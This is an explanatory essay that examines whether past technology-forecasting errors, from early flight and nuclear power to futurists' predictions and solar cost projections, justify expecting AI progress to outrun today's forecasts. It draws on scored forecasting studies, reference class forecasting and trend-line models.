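# Do past technological surprises justify expecting AI to exceed forecasts?

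## What does it mean for technology to outrun expectations?

In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of a forecasting panel, predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He tentatively predicted 97% for 2030. By September 2026 the best score was already 94%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the miss and adds that he had been more bullish than most. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, had measured 87% on the easiest three of its four tiers by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

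Technology forecasting means stating in advance when a machine will be able to do something, how well, at what price or with what consequences. If the forecaster writes the forecast down, anyone can later compare it with the outcome. A surprise is the gap between the two, and it has a size and a direction. A forecast is too slow if the event came earlier or the score was higher than predicted, and too fast if the event came later or the score was lower. Todd's forecast was too slow by 62 percentage points, with three months left.

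Surprises like this one feed a popular argument about AI:

1. Past forecasts of technology, and of AI in particular, were mostly too slow.
2. Today's forecasts of AI belong with those past forecasts.
3. So today's forecasts are probably too slow as well, and anyone who relies on them should move them.

In November 2026, the commentator Richard Hanania gave the everyday version of the premise about the record in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, which is that people keep predicting AI will never do some particular thing, and then it does. Checking whether that is a fair picture requires collecting forecasts made in advance, including the unremarkable ones that came true, and counting how many underestimated the technology and how many overestimated it.

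Even if the record of past forecasts is as lopsided as people believe, today's forecasts may be different, because forecasters may have noticed their mistake. Todd thinks he did. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a speed-up in AI progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He also failed to appreciate that on a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. There are separate disputes about which past cases resemble today's and about how to use probability theory to predict the next miss from a run of past ones.

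### Three ways to move a forecast

The word "move" in the conclusion can mean shifting the central estimate earlier, keeping that estimate but widening the range in both directions, or no longer trusting AI forecasts at all. People often confuse these three responses, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

A forecaster's median is the date that they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. In a survey, "the median expert" is the person whose answer is in the middle when the answers are put in order. A median can differ from the single most likely date. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, followed the course of events its writers thought most likely, and Todd points out that events in it happen earlier than their medians. An 80% range is a span of dates that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Calibration is how closely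 stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and about four in five of their 80% ranges contain the outcome.

In this invented example, two forecasters, A and B, both gave a median year for each of the same five events, with an 80% range extending two years either side.

| Event | Year it happened | A's median | A's error | B's median | B's error |
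|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years too slow | 2021 | 3 years too slow |
| 2 | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years too slow | 2016 | 3 years too fast |
| 3 | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years too slow | 2025 | 4 years too slow |
| 4 | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years too slow | 2018 | 4 years too fast |
| 5 | 2024 | 2027 | 3 years too slow | 2024 | none |

A and B are equally badly calibrated. Only one range in five contains the outcome for either of them, where about four should. But they need different remedies. A's errors all have the same direction and average three years, so moving A's medians three years earlier brings every outcome inside the range without making the ranges any wider. The same shift would do nothing for B, whose errors average zero. B needs ranges about twice as wide. (With real forecasts, five events would be far too few to tell an A from a B.)

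Shifting a forecast earlier and widening it have different practical consequences. Someone might expect a certain AI capability in 2040, with a 10% chance that it arrives before 2032 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2055. Shifting the whole forecast earlier raises the probability of arrival before 2032 and lowers the probability of arrival after 2055, while widening it raises both. A person who cites past surprises as a reason to prepare for a sudden arrival could mean either change, but a person who says that AI will beat the forecasts can only mean the shift.

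If forecasts carry no information about when AI will reach a given level, they give us no reason to expect AI to reach it sooner than forecast.

### Whose expectations, and of what

Whether a technology outruns expectations depends on whose expectations are used, because people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups, asked in April and May 2026, expected an AI system to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question used the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments on mostly short-range political and economic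 questions), 2030 among domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of the field) and 2037 among the public. If the first such system arrived in 2029, it would be eight years earlier than the public's median forecast, one year earlier than the experts' and one year later than the superforecasters'.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On this question the median forecasts were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median more than seven months before the end of the year, but not yet the medians of the other two groups.

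Which group expects faster progress can also change. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than domain experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. Company leaders have mostly overestimated the pace of AI progress. Their forecasts were slightly too fast over the 18 months that Todd reviewed, and he suggests that interpreting a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

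Even the FrontierMath results did not surprise everyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another set of forecasters whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%; the actual score was 40.7%. They expected more from 2025 than Todd expected from 2025 and 2026 together. They were also fairly close on most of the other tests, though their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

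Expectations can come from trend extrapolation instead of a forecaster. This method assumes that a measured rate of change will continue, so a fitted line gives a value for any future date. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. By his account, those extrapolations overestimated progress in the same year that AI beat Todd's panel forecast by a wide margin. Some of the contrast comes from differences in what was measured. METR's tasks have clear pass marks, and Naam objects that real work is messier.

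What is being forecast matters as much as whose forecast it is. Capability is what a system can do in a test. Cost is the price of having it do that, and adoption is how widely people use it. Effect is what changes in work, revenue, the economy or society. A single forecasting question can combine several of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system could meet the capability condition years before it met the cost condition.

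The same forecasters can be right about one measure and wrong about another. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, taken together, forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would become in public debate. Todd missed badly on mathematics, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement "have clearly been correct" and finds the absence of disruption all the more puzzling. A record of surprises in test scores therefore supports adjusting forecasts of test scores, but extending the argument to jobs or economic growth requires a further premise.

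### Correcting forecasts from past errors

The idea of correcting a forecast using the record of similar forecasts comes from the psychology of planning. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's plot and author, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. Forecasting from the particular causes in a case is now called the inside view, and forecasting from how similar past cases turned out is called the outside view. The set of past cases is the reference class.

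Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on information about the particular case even when it is limited. One result is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of running late, and often even when they are penalized for it. This is partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten independent hazards like these, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%, even though a planner who considers them one by one will find each unlikely.

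Their remedy treats the centre and the range of a forecast separately. For the centre, the analyst starts from the average of the reference class and moves only part of the way towards the expert's own estimate:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for worthless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. To estimate the range, the analyst multiplies the spread of outcomes in the whole class by √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.4, the range for a single book is still 92% as wide as the range for all books of its type, which is wider than most people expect.

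In the formula, fully distrusting a forecast means setting ρ to 0, which removes the expert's opinion and leaves only the class. Kahneman and Tversky held that expert intuitions contain useful information but are biased in predictable ways, so they generally recommended correcting them rather than discarding them. They also admitted that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a routine for public works, called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

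1. Identify a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The first practical use came in 2004, with a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added a 25% allowance, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers at the engineering firm Ove Arup instead based the allowance on the overruns of past rail projects. They estimated that the line needed 40% on top of the base cost, or £357 million, for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57%, or £400 million, for an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, three years late and smaller than planned, and cost roughly £628 million in 2004 prices, more than even the higher estimate.

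In Edinburgh, the reviewers needed only the percentage by which earlier budgets had been wrong, so they never had to ask what might go wrong with the project itself. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended comparing overruns rather than costs because overruns are easier to compare across unlike projects. The argument about AI likewise depends on comparing forecasts rather than technologies. A forecast of AI may resemble earlier forecasts even if AI is unlike any earlier technology.

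Reference class forecasting, however, was developed to correct optimism. Planners expected their projects to cost less and finish sooner than they did, so forecasters used the record of past projects to raise the estimates. The argument about AI instead uses the record to correct pessimism, in the narrow sense of expecting too little progress too late, so the explanation that made the original correction convincing does not apply. Flyvbjerg attributes late projects to planners who overlook hazards and planners who shade their figures to win funding. Neither cause would make outsiders predict AI progress too late. Company leaders, who forecast their own projects, are more like Flyvbjerg's planners and, consistent with this, have predicted progress somewhat too early. Psychologists have also found that people tend to overestimate how long *other* people's tasks will take. The similarity to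 AI's outside observers is suggestive, but predicting when a colleague will finish an essay is very different from predicting progress on a mathematics benchmark.

Flyvbjerg had two grounds for treating cost overruns as bias rather than bad luck or poor data. The average error was far from zero (44.7% for rail), and the errors had not shrunk over 70 years of records, despite better models. The 2017 essay *The Outside View isn’t magic* makes a similar distinction between errors caused by an incomplete model and errors caused by human bias. The first kind tends to fade as people meet the same situation again and add what was missing, while the second persists. On that view, a correction for bias can apply across eras even if their technologies have nothing in common, and one of the essay's valid examples is the observation that things can happen faster than some people think. Todd's two mistakes,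 a misjudged trend and a misread curve, look like the kind that fades. If most past forecasts of AI were too slow for reasons like his, today's forecasters may already have fixed those mistakes, in which case adjusting their estimates again would correct the same error twice.

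## Have forecasts of technology usually been too slow or too fast?

Some of the best-known forecasts that were too slow concerned flight. On October 7, 1903, an aeroplane that Samuel Langley had built with money from the US War Department fell into the Potomac River. Two days later *The New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might take one to ten million years to produce a machine that really flew. Later that month the astronomer Simon Newcomb, writing in the magazine *The Independent*, compared human flight with squaring the circle and wondered whether people would have to give it up. The Wright brothers flew on December 17. In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

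In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech. By his own later account, it led him to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

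Few of these remarks can be scored as forecasts, and only Wright's has a serious date. It was 48 years too slow, but he made it after a disappointing season of glider trials, and the source is a recollection from seven years later. The newspaper's figure of millions of years was a joke. Newcomb gave no date and did not insist that flight was impossible. According to *The Times*, Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that these were a hopeless way to produce energy. Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, which physicists had discovered only the year before, and nobody could make it work until after the discovery of uranium fission in 1938.

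In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that outsiders should not expect a clear warning that a breakthrough is near, because even people close to the work have been badly wrong shortly before it succeeded. He cites Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away, and Fermi, who by Yudkowsky's account was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky does not conclude that breakthroughs usually beat forecasts. He notes that people also said "fifty years" when a technology was still decades away, so hearing it does not mean a breakthrough is near. His argument supports widening the range of dates in a forecast rather than moving the forecast earlier.

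### Promises that came late or never

Forecasts that were too fast are just as easy to find. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that his listeners' children would have electricity too cheap to meter. A year later the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no one had by 1975. The American government certified a flying car, the Airphibian, in 1950, but hardly anyone bought one.

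Science fiction writers made similar mistakes in their non-fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) quotes Arthur C. Clarke expecting in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. In 1960, Clarke imagined factories running on cheap fusion power and extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Isaac Asimov thought in 1964 that by 2014 ground transport would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

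The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic but adds that this is not always true. Predictions of helicopter commuting and underwater cities have not come true, but mobile phones, computers, cars and railways all spread further than people had expected, and sometimes further than their inventors had. Forecasts about a single technology can also err in both directions. People underestimated how far railways would spread, but both supporters and opponents wrongly expected them to replace horses. Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905 because people and goods needed horses to reach the station.

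Such stories cannot show which error is more common. Suppose there are 100 old forecasts, of which 30 were too slow, 30 too fast and 40 about right. One person collects stories about sceptics who were proved wrong and another collects broken promises. Each remembers half of the errors that suit the collection and a tenth of the errors that do not, and neither remembers the accurate forecasts. (The numbers are invented.)

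| Outcome | All forecasts | Collector of sceptics' mistakes | Collector of broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| About right | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Too fast | 30 | 3 | 15 |

The first collector finds five forecasts that were too slow for every one that was too fast, and the second finds the reverse, although the full set is evenly balanced. Collecting more stories in the same way would not help. From 1,000 forecasts with the same balance, the first collector would have 150 that were too slow and 30 that were too fast, which looks more convincing but still reflects only what the collector remembers.

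Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found this habit on both sides of a related dispute. His *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) reports that people who think long-range forecasting is possible usually list a few forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly.

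### What the scored studies measured

The alternative is to take a whole list of forecasts and score every one that can be checked. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) did this for the 100 technical innovations that the strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed as very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) assessed technology forecasts from many sources. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up for Open Philanthropy by one of Fye's co-authors, covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined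 forecasts of land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel.

| Study | Forecasts | Test of a correct forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, all for the year 2000 | Average grade of "okay" or better from a panel of eight experts | About 45% correct |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the stated year | 38–39% correct up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
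| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range if there was one | 37% correct on technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, nearly all for 2020 | System tested, on sale or in use in any advanced country by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is correct if the event comes between 1997 and 2003.

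Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from these rules. If someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a robotic scout vehicle in 2020, and one went on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti's rule would give the forecast full credit because the vehicle existed by 2020. The 30% rule would count the same forecast as wrong, and too slow, because the vehicle had to appear within seven and a half years of 2020.

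Other choices made the military test harder. Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements into flat predictions and finished scoring two years before the deadline. They regard their result as evidence that long-range forecasting can be quite accurate, and they repeat the figure as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

### Which way the errors went

A hit rate does not show whether the missed forecasts were too fast or too slow, and two of these studies could hardly detect a forecast that was too slow. Kahn and Wiener's innovations all had the same deadline of 2000, and Albright's scoring counted one that arrived in 1975 as a success, just like one that arrived in 1999. The roughly 55 failures were therefore forecasts that were too fast, apart from any that the panel misjudged or could not interpret. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining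 with nuclear explosives and an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

In Kott and Perconti's test, a forecast could be too slow only if it predicted that a weapon would not be available. A few of their 81 statements did, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been very confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so they must have given each innovation on the main list a chance above 83%. Only about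 45 arrived. Because these were forecasts that innovations would arrive by a deadline, being overconfident meant expecting them too soon.

Two studies used the 30% rule, which can detect errors in both directions, and neither found an overall bias. Fye and colleagues report that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it, and Mullins reached the same conclusion for long-range forecasts. These studies are the most direct evidence on this question, and they suggest that technology forecasts are not usually too slow.

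However, it leaves out forecasts of things that never arrived, because a study can measure an error in timing only if the event has happened. This gap is serious, as the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample show. Nearly all of them came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. Of the 58 she analysed, 19 had come true, on average about six years earlier than predicted. Judging by those 19 alone, the experts were too slow. But the other 39 had not come true even though their dates had passed, so about two-thirds of the forecasts were too fast or wrong altogether.

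Even the 19 may exaggerate how slow the experts' forecasts were, because some of the RAND forecasts described things that seemed to exist already. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the American army already had the bazooka in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts.

The date of the check adds to the problem by limiting how late a counted event can be. An event that a forecaster in 1964 expected in 2000 could have come up to 36 years early, but it could have come at most 18 years late and still have entered the average when Mullins reported in 2018. Early and late arrivals could therefore balance among the events that have happened even if the forecasts were mostly too fast.

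Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the study, warns against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. One forecast was that 52% of German women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. If employment was changing slowly, an error of one percentage point could make this forecast many years off when treated this way. For a quantity that doubles every year, a forecast of half the true value is only one year off.

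All four studies also leave out technologies that none of the listed forecasters predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation than the difficulty of interpreting old forecasts, since an army can lose to a weapon it failed to foresee. Experts may be especially likely to miss such technologies because, as the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns, they can overlook solutions from outside their own fields.

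The record would look quite different if every unforeseen invention counted as a forecast that was too slow, but there is no obvious way to count such inventions. They also matter less for the argument about AI, which concerns dated forecasts of specific events, such as an AI system completing eight-hour software tasks. The relevant historical errors are predictions that gave the wrong date for an event.

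### Computing as an exception

Forecasters did much better on information technology than on other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The panel's favourites included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business.

The military forecasts show the same pattern. Those on sensing, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those on weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In the first group, 36 of 38 statements were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 in the second, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright's explanation is that computing already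 had steady trends in cost and capability by 1967.

Computing is the field in these studies closest to AI, so if forecasters had consistently underestimated computers, that would be a good reason to expect AI to arrive early too. A high hit rate under a deadline rule can't exclude such a pattern, because an innovation that came twenty years early would still count as a success. Fye and colleagues' result is more informative because their rule penalised early arrivals as well as late ones. If computers had regularly arrived much earlier than forecast, forecasts about them should have scored worse than others under that rule, but they scored better.

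### Grading the futurists

Graders disagree widely about the accuracy of individual futurists' predictions. Scores for one published list by the inventor Ray Kurzweil range from 7% to 86%.

The high figure includes 115 of 147 predictions graded as correct and another 12 that were off by a year or two. Without those 12, it would be 78%. It can fall much further if the grader also rejects predictions that only loosely resemble what happened. Two assessments that Karnofsky describes fall in between. In one, roughly as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. In the other, which covered his predictions about 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

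Kurzweil's wrong forecasts have mostly been too fast. In 2001 he expected that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He estimated the gain at the time as almost half a year per year, but it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasters are as bad as sceptics claim. He avoided people famous for having been right and asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to score the predictions in the non-fiction of the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's report, described the result as not great but not terrible. The figures below are Karnofsky's, for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

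| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Success rates in the small categories that look most impressive depend heavily on how ambiguous predictions are counted. Asimov was right on 11 of 15 clear-cut predictions about what technology could do (73%). If his eight ambiguous ones count as wrong, the rate falls to 48%.

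Forecasters often word their predictions vaguely, which makes it hard to judge whether they were too slow or too fast. The RAND study of 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Open Philanthropy points out, this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Albright's panellists also disagreed widely about how many of Kahn and Wiener's predicted innovations had happened.

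Graders can still disagree when they use the same rubric. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score predictions from a single Asimov article. The model found ten of the predictions that Arb's human readers had found, and gave seven of those ten the same score. The sample is tiny. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so two independent graders might well agree less often.

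The choice of forecasters matters as much as the strictness of the grading. Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists is full of people with sweeping visions, and on the strict standard that gives Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku gets 3%. The programmer Steve Yegge gets 50% on the same standard, but he is not on that list, and adding people remembered for their foresight means selecting on the result. Karnofsky chose the Big Three because he half-remembered the phrase and looked up who they were, which is a simple method and hard to manipulate. But three writers are a small sample, and Heinlein got only one of 17 bold predictions right, far worse than the other two.

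Karnofsky and the strict graders mainly disagree about how much information forecasts contain, the ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. Karnofsky thinks a hit rate near 50% on predictions that were far from obvious justifies taking long-range AI forecasts seriously. He may be right, but the hit rate does not show whether to move those forecasts earlier or later. Most of the Big Three's predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions, and these assigned dates cannot show whether the writer was too slow or too fast.

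### Sceptical elites and impatient futurists

Forecasts that are too slow and forecasts that are too fast may typically come from different people. In an early post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impressions after tracking down many old predictions. He thought that respectable opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists are much better at judging what is possible but often expect it too soon. On this view, Newcomb and Rutherford are typical of respectable opinion, and Clarke and Kurzweil are typical futurists.

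The scored studies give moderate support to the half about futurists. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast missed their deadline, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Kott and Perconti's results also fit. They judged that 72 of their 81 statements, or 89%, pointed to an area in which research had advanced and was still active, but only 66 were at least half right about what would exist. Forecasts that met the first standard but not the second had probably picked a promising technology and expected it too early. Fye and colleagues found that timing errors were evenly balanced, which counts against the impression, but less than it seems to, because their timing errors also cover only events that happened.

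Judgements of what is possible are harder to test. If a prediction that something is feasible has no deadline, it can be proved wrong only by showing that the thing is impossible. Human hibernation, for example, may still arrive. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, one reader complained that futurists had entirely missed home computers and the web. Another replied that Murray Leinster's 1946 story *A Logic Named Joe* had described networked home computers. A third pointed out that so much science fiction has been published that some story would fit almost any invention.

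Nobody seems to have tested the half about elites by taking a representative sample of what scientists, officials and newspaper editors believed at some past date and checking all of it. The evidence consists of striking remarks, which have all the problems of remembered cases, and opinion at the time can turn out to be less one-sided than the remarks. The *New York Times* editorial of 1903 mocked a machine that the War Department had thought promising enough to support with $50,000. Official opinion was divided, and the optimists in government had backed an aeroplane that failed.

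Accuracy may also depend on when a forecast was made. One reader of the post, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, reported that forecasts from around 1900 had turned out far better than those made between 1950 and 1970, and that overoptimism was the more common error overall. Kahn and Wiener's list and the RAND study both date from the 1960s, soon after nuclear power, jet travel and spaceflight had arrived in quick succession. Forecasters who expected that pace to continue overestimated the speed of much of the progress that followed, and their forecasts are a large part of the record that can now be checked.

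## Do trend lines predict technology better than experts do?

Albright thought forecasts of computing were so accurate because its trends were steady. If so, a forecaster with a long numerical record might do as well by extending the trend line as by asking an engineer. Researchers have tested this mostly on costs, because cost can be measured for products as different as transistors, milk and solar panels.

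Two rules for extending a trend line are the most widely used. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. (Gordon Moore himself predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.) Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

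The two rules usually give similar forecasts because production often grows exponentially for decades, and a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is then also a fixed percentage fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Using both therefore gives little protection against error.

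### How far off a trend line can be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the steady yearly change. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

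To forecast *t* years ahead, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the past *m* years and assumes that this average will continue. This can go wrong in two ways. First, *t* new shocks will arrive. If each has a standard deviation of *s*, together they contribute a variance of *s*²*t*. Second, the estimated drift is slightly wrong, with a variance of *s*²/*m*, and applying it for *t* years multiplies the mistake by *t*. This adds *s*²*t*²/*m*, so the total is

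error variance ≈ *s*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Suppose *s* is 0.15, roughly the figure for solar panels, and the forecaster has 20 years of data and looks 10 years ahead. The term in brackets is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and the standard error is 0.15 × √15, or about 0.58. Because the costs are in natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If the line predicts a price of $1, the actual price has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 56 cents and $1.80.

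The same error can be expressed in years. If costs fall by 10% a year, a factor of 1.8 is between five and six years of progress, so the price forecast for ten years from now could easily arrive five years early or late. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, with larger shocks (*s* = 0.24). The formula gives a factor of 2.5 for them, but that is less than two years of progress, so a forecast can be far off on cost and still be close on the date. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally have larger shocks.

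They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on just five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, probably because shocks come in runs, with one good year tending to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched both the growth of the errors over time and their spread, although they had chosen the size of the allowance to fit those errors. In the example above, the allowance widens the factor from 1.8 to about 2.2.

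The direction of these errors matters most for the argument about AI. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, they predicted slightly faster cost declines than occurred, but few technologies had records long enough to check. Trend lines have therefore not usually underestimated progress, as the popular argument says forecasters have.

The sample limits how far this result extends. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and used the full record to drop 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals and materials, and only four are computer or electronic hardware.

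### Solar power

In 2013 dollars, solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year, yet the models that governments use to plan climate policy kept projecting much slower declines. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

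| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35 |
| Outcome | 15% | 20 |

The trend was too slow as well, but by a factor of about 1.8, which is one standard error in the worked example and quite ordinary for a ten-year forecast. The average projection was out by a factor of nearly four. (The comparison is rough, because the long-run trend is for panels and the projections covered whole systems.)

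Many of the modellers also used Wright's law, but they added floors below which costs could not fall and limited how quickly solar plants could be built, since the models otherwise produced implausibly fast construction. Each of these constraints made solar look more expensive or scarcer. Real costs have since fallen below several of the floors. The modellers called their results projections, meaning the consequences of a scenario, rather than forecasts. That is a fair defence of the modellers, but not of anyone who used the results to predict the price of solar power.

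Way and colleagues' own trend forecasts did much better on past data, though the tests gave them some advantage. Wright's law requires a figure for future production, and the tests used the actual figure, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict.

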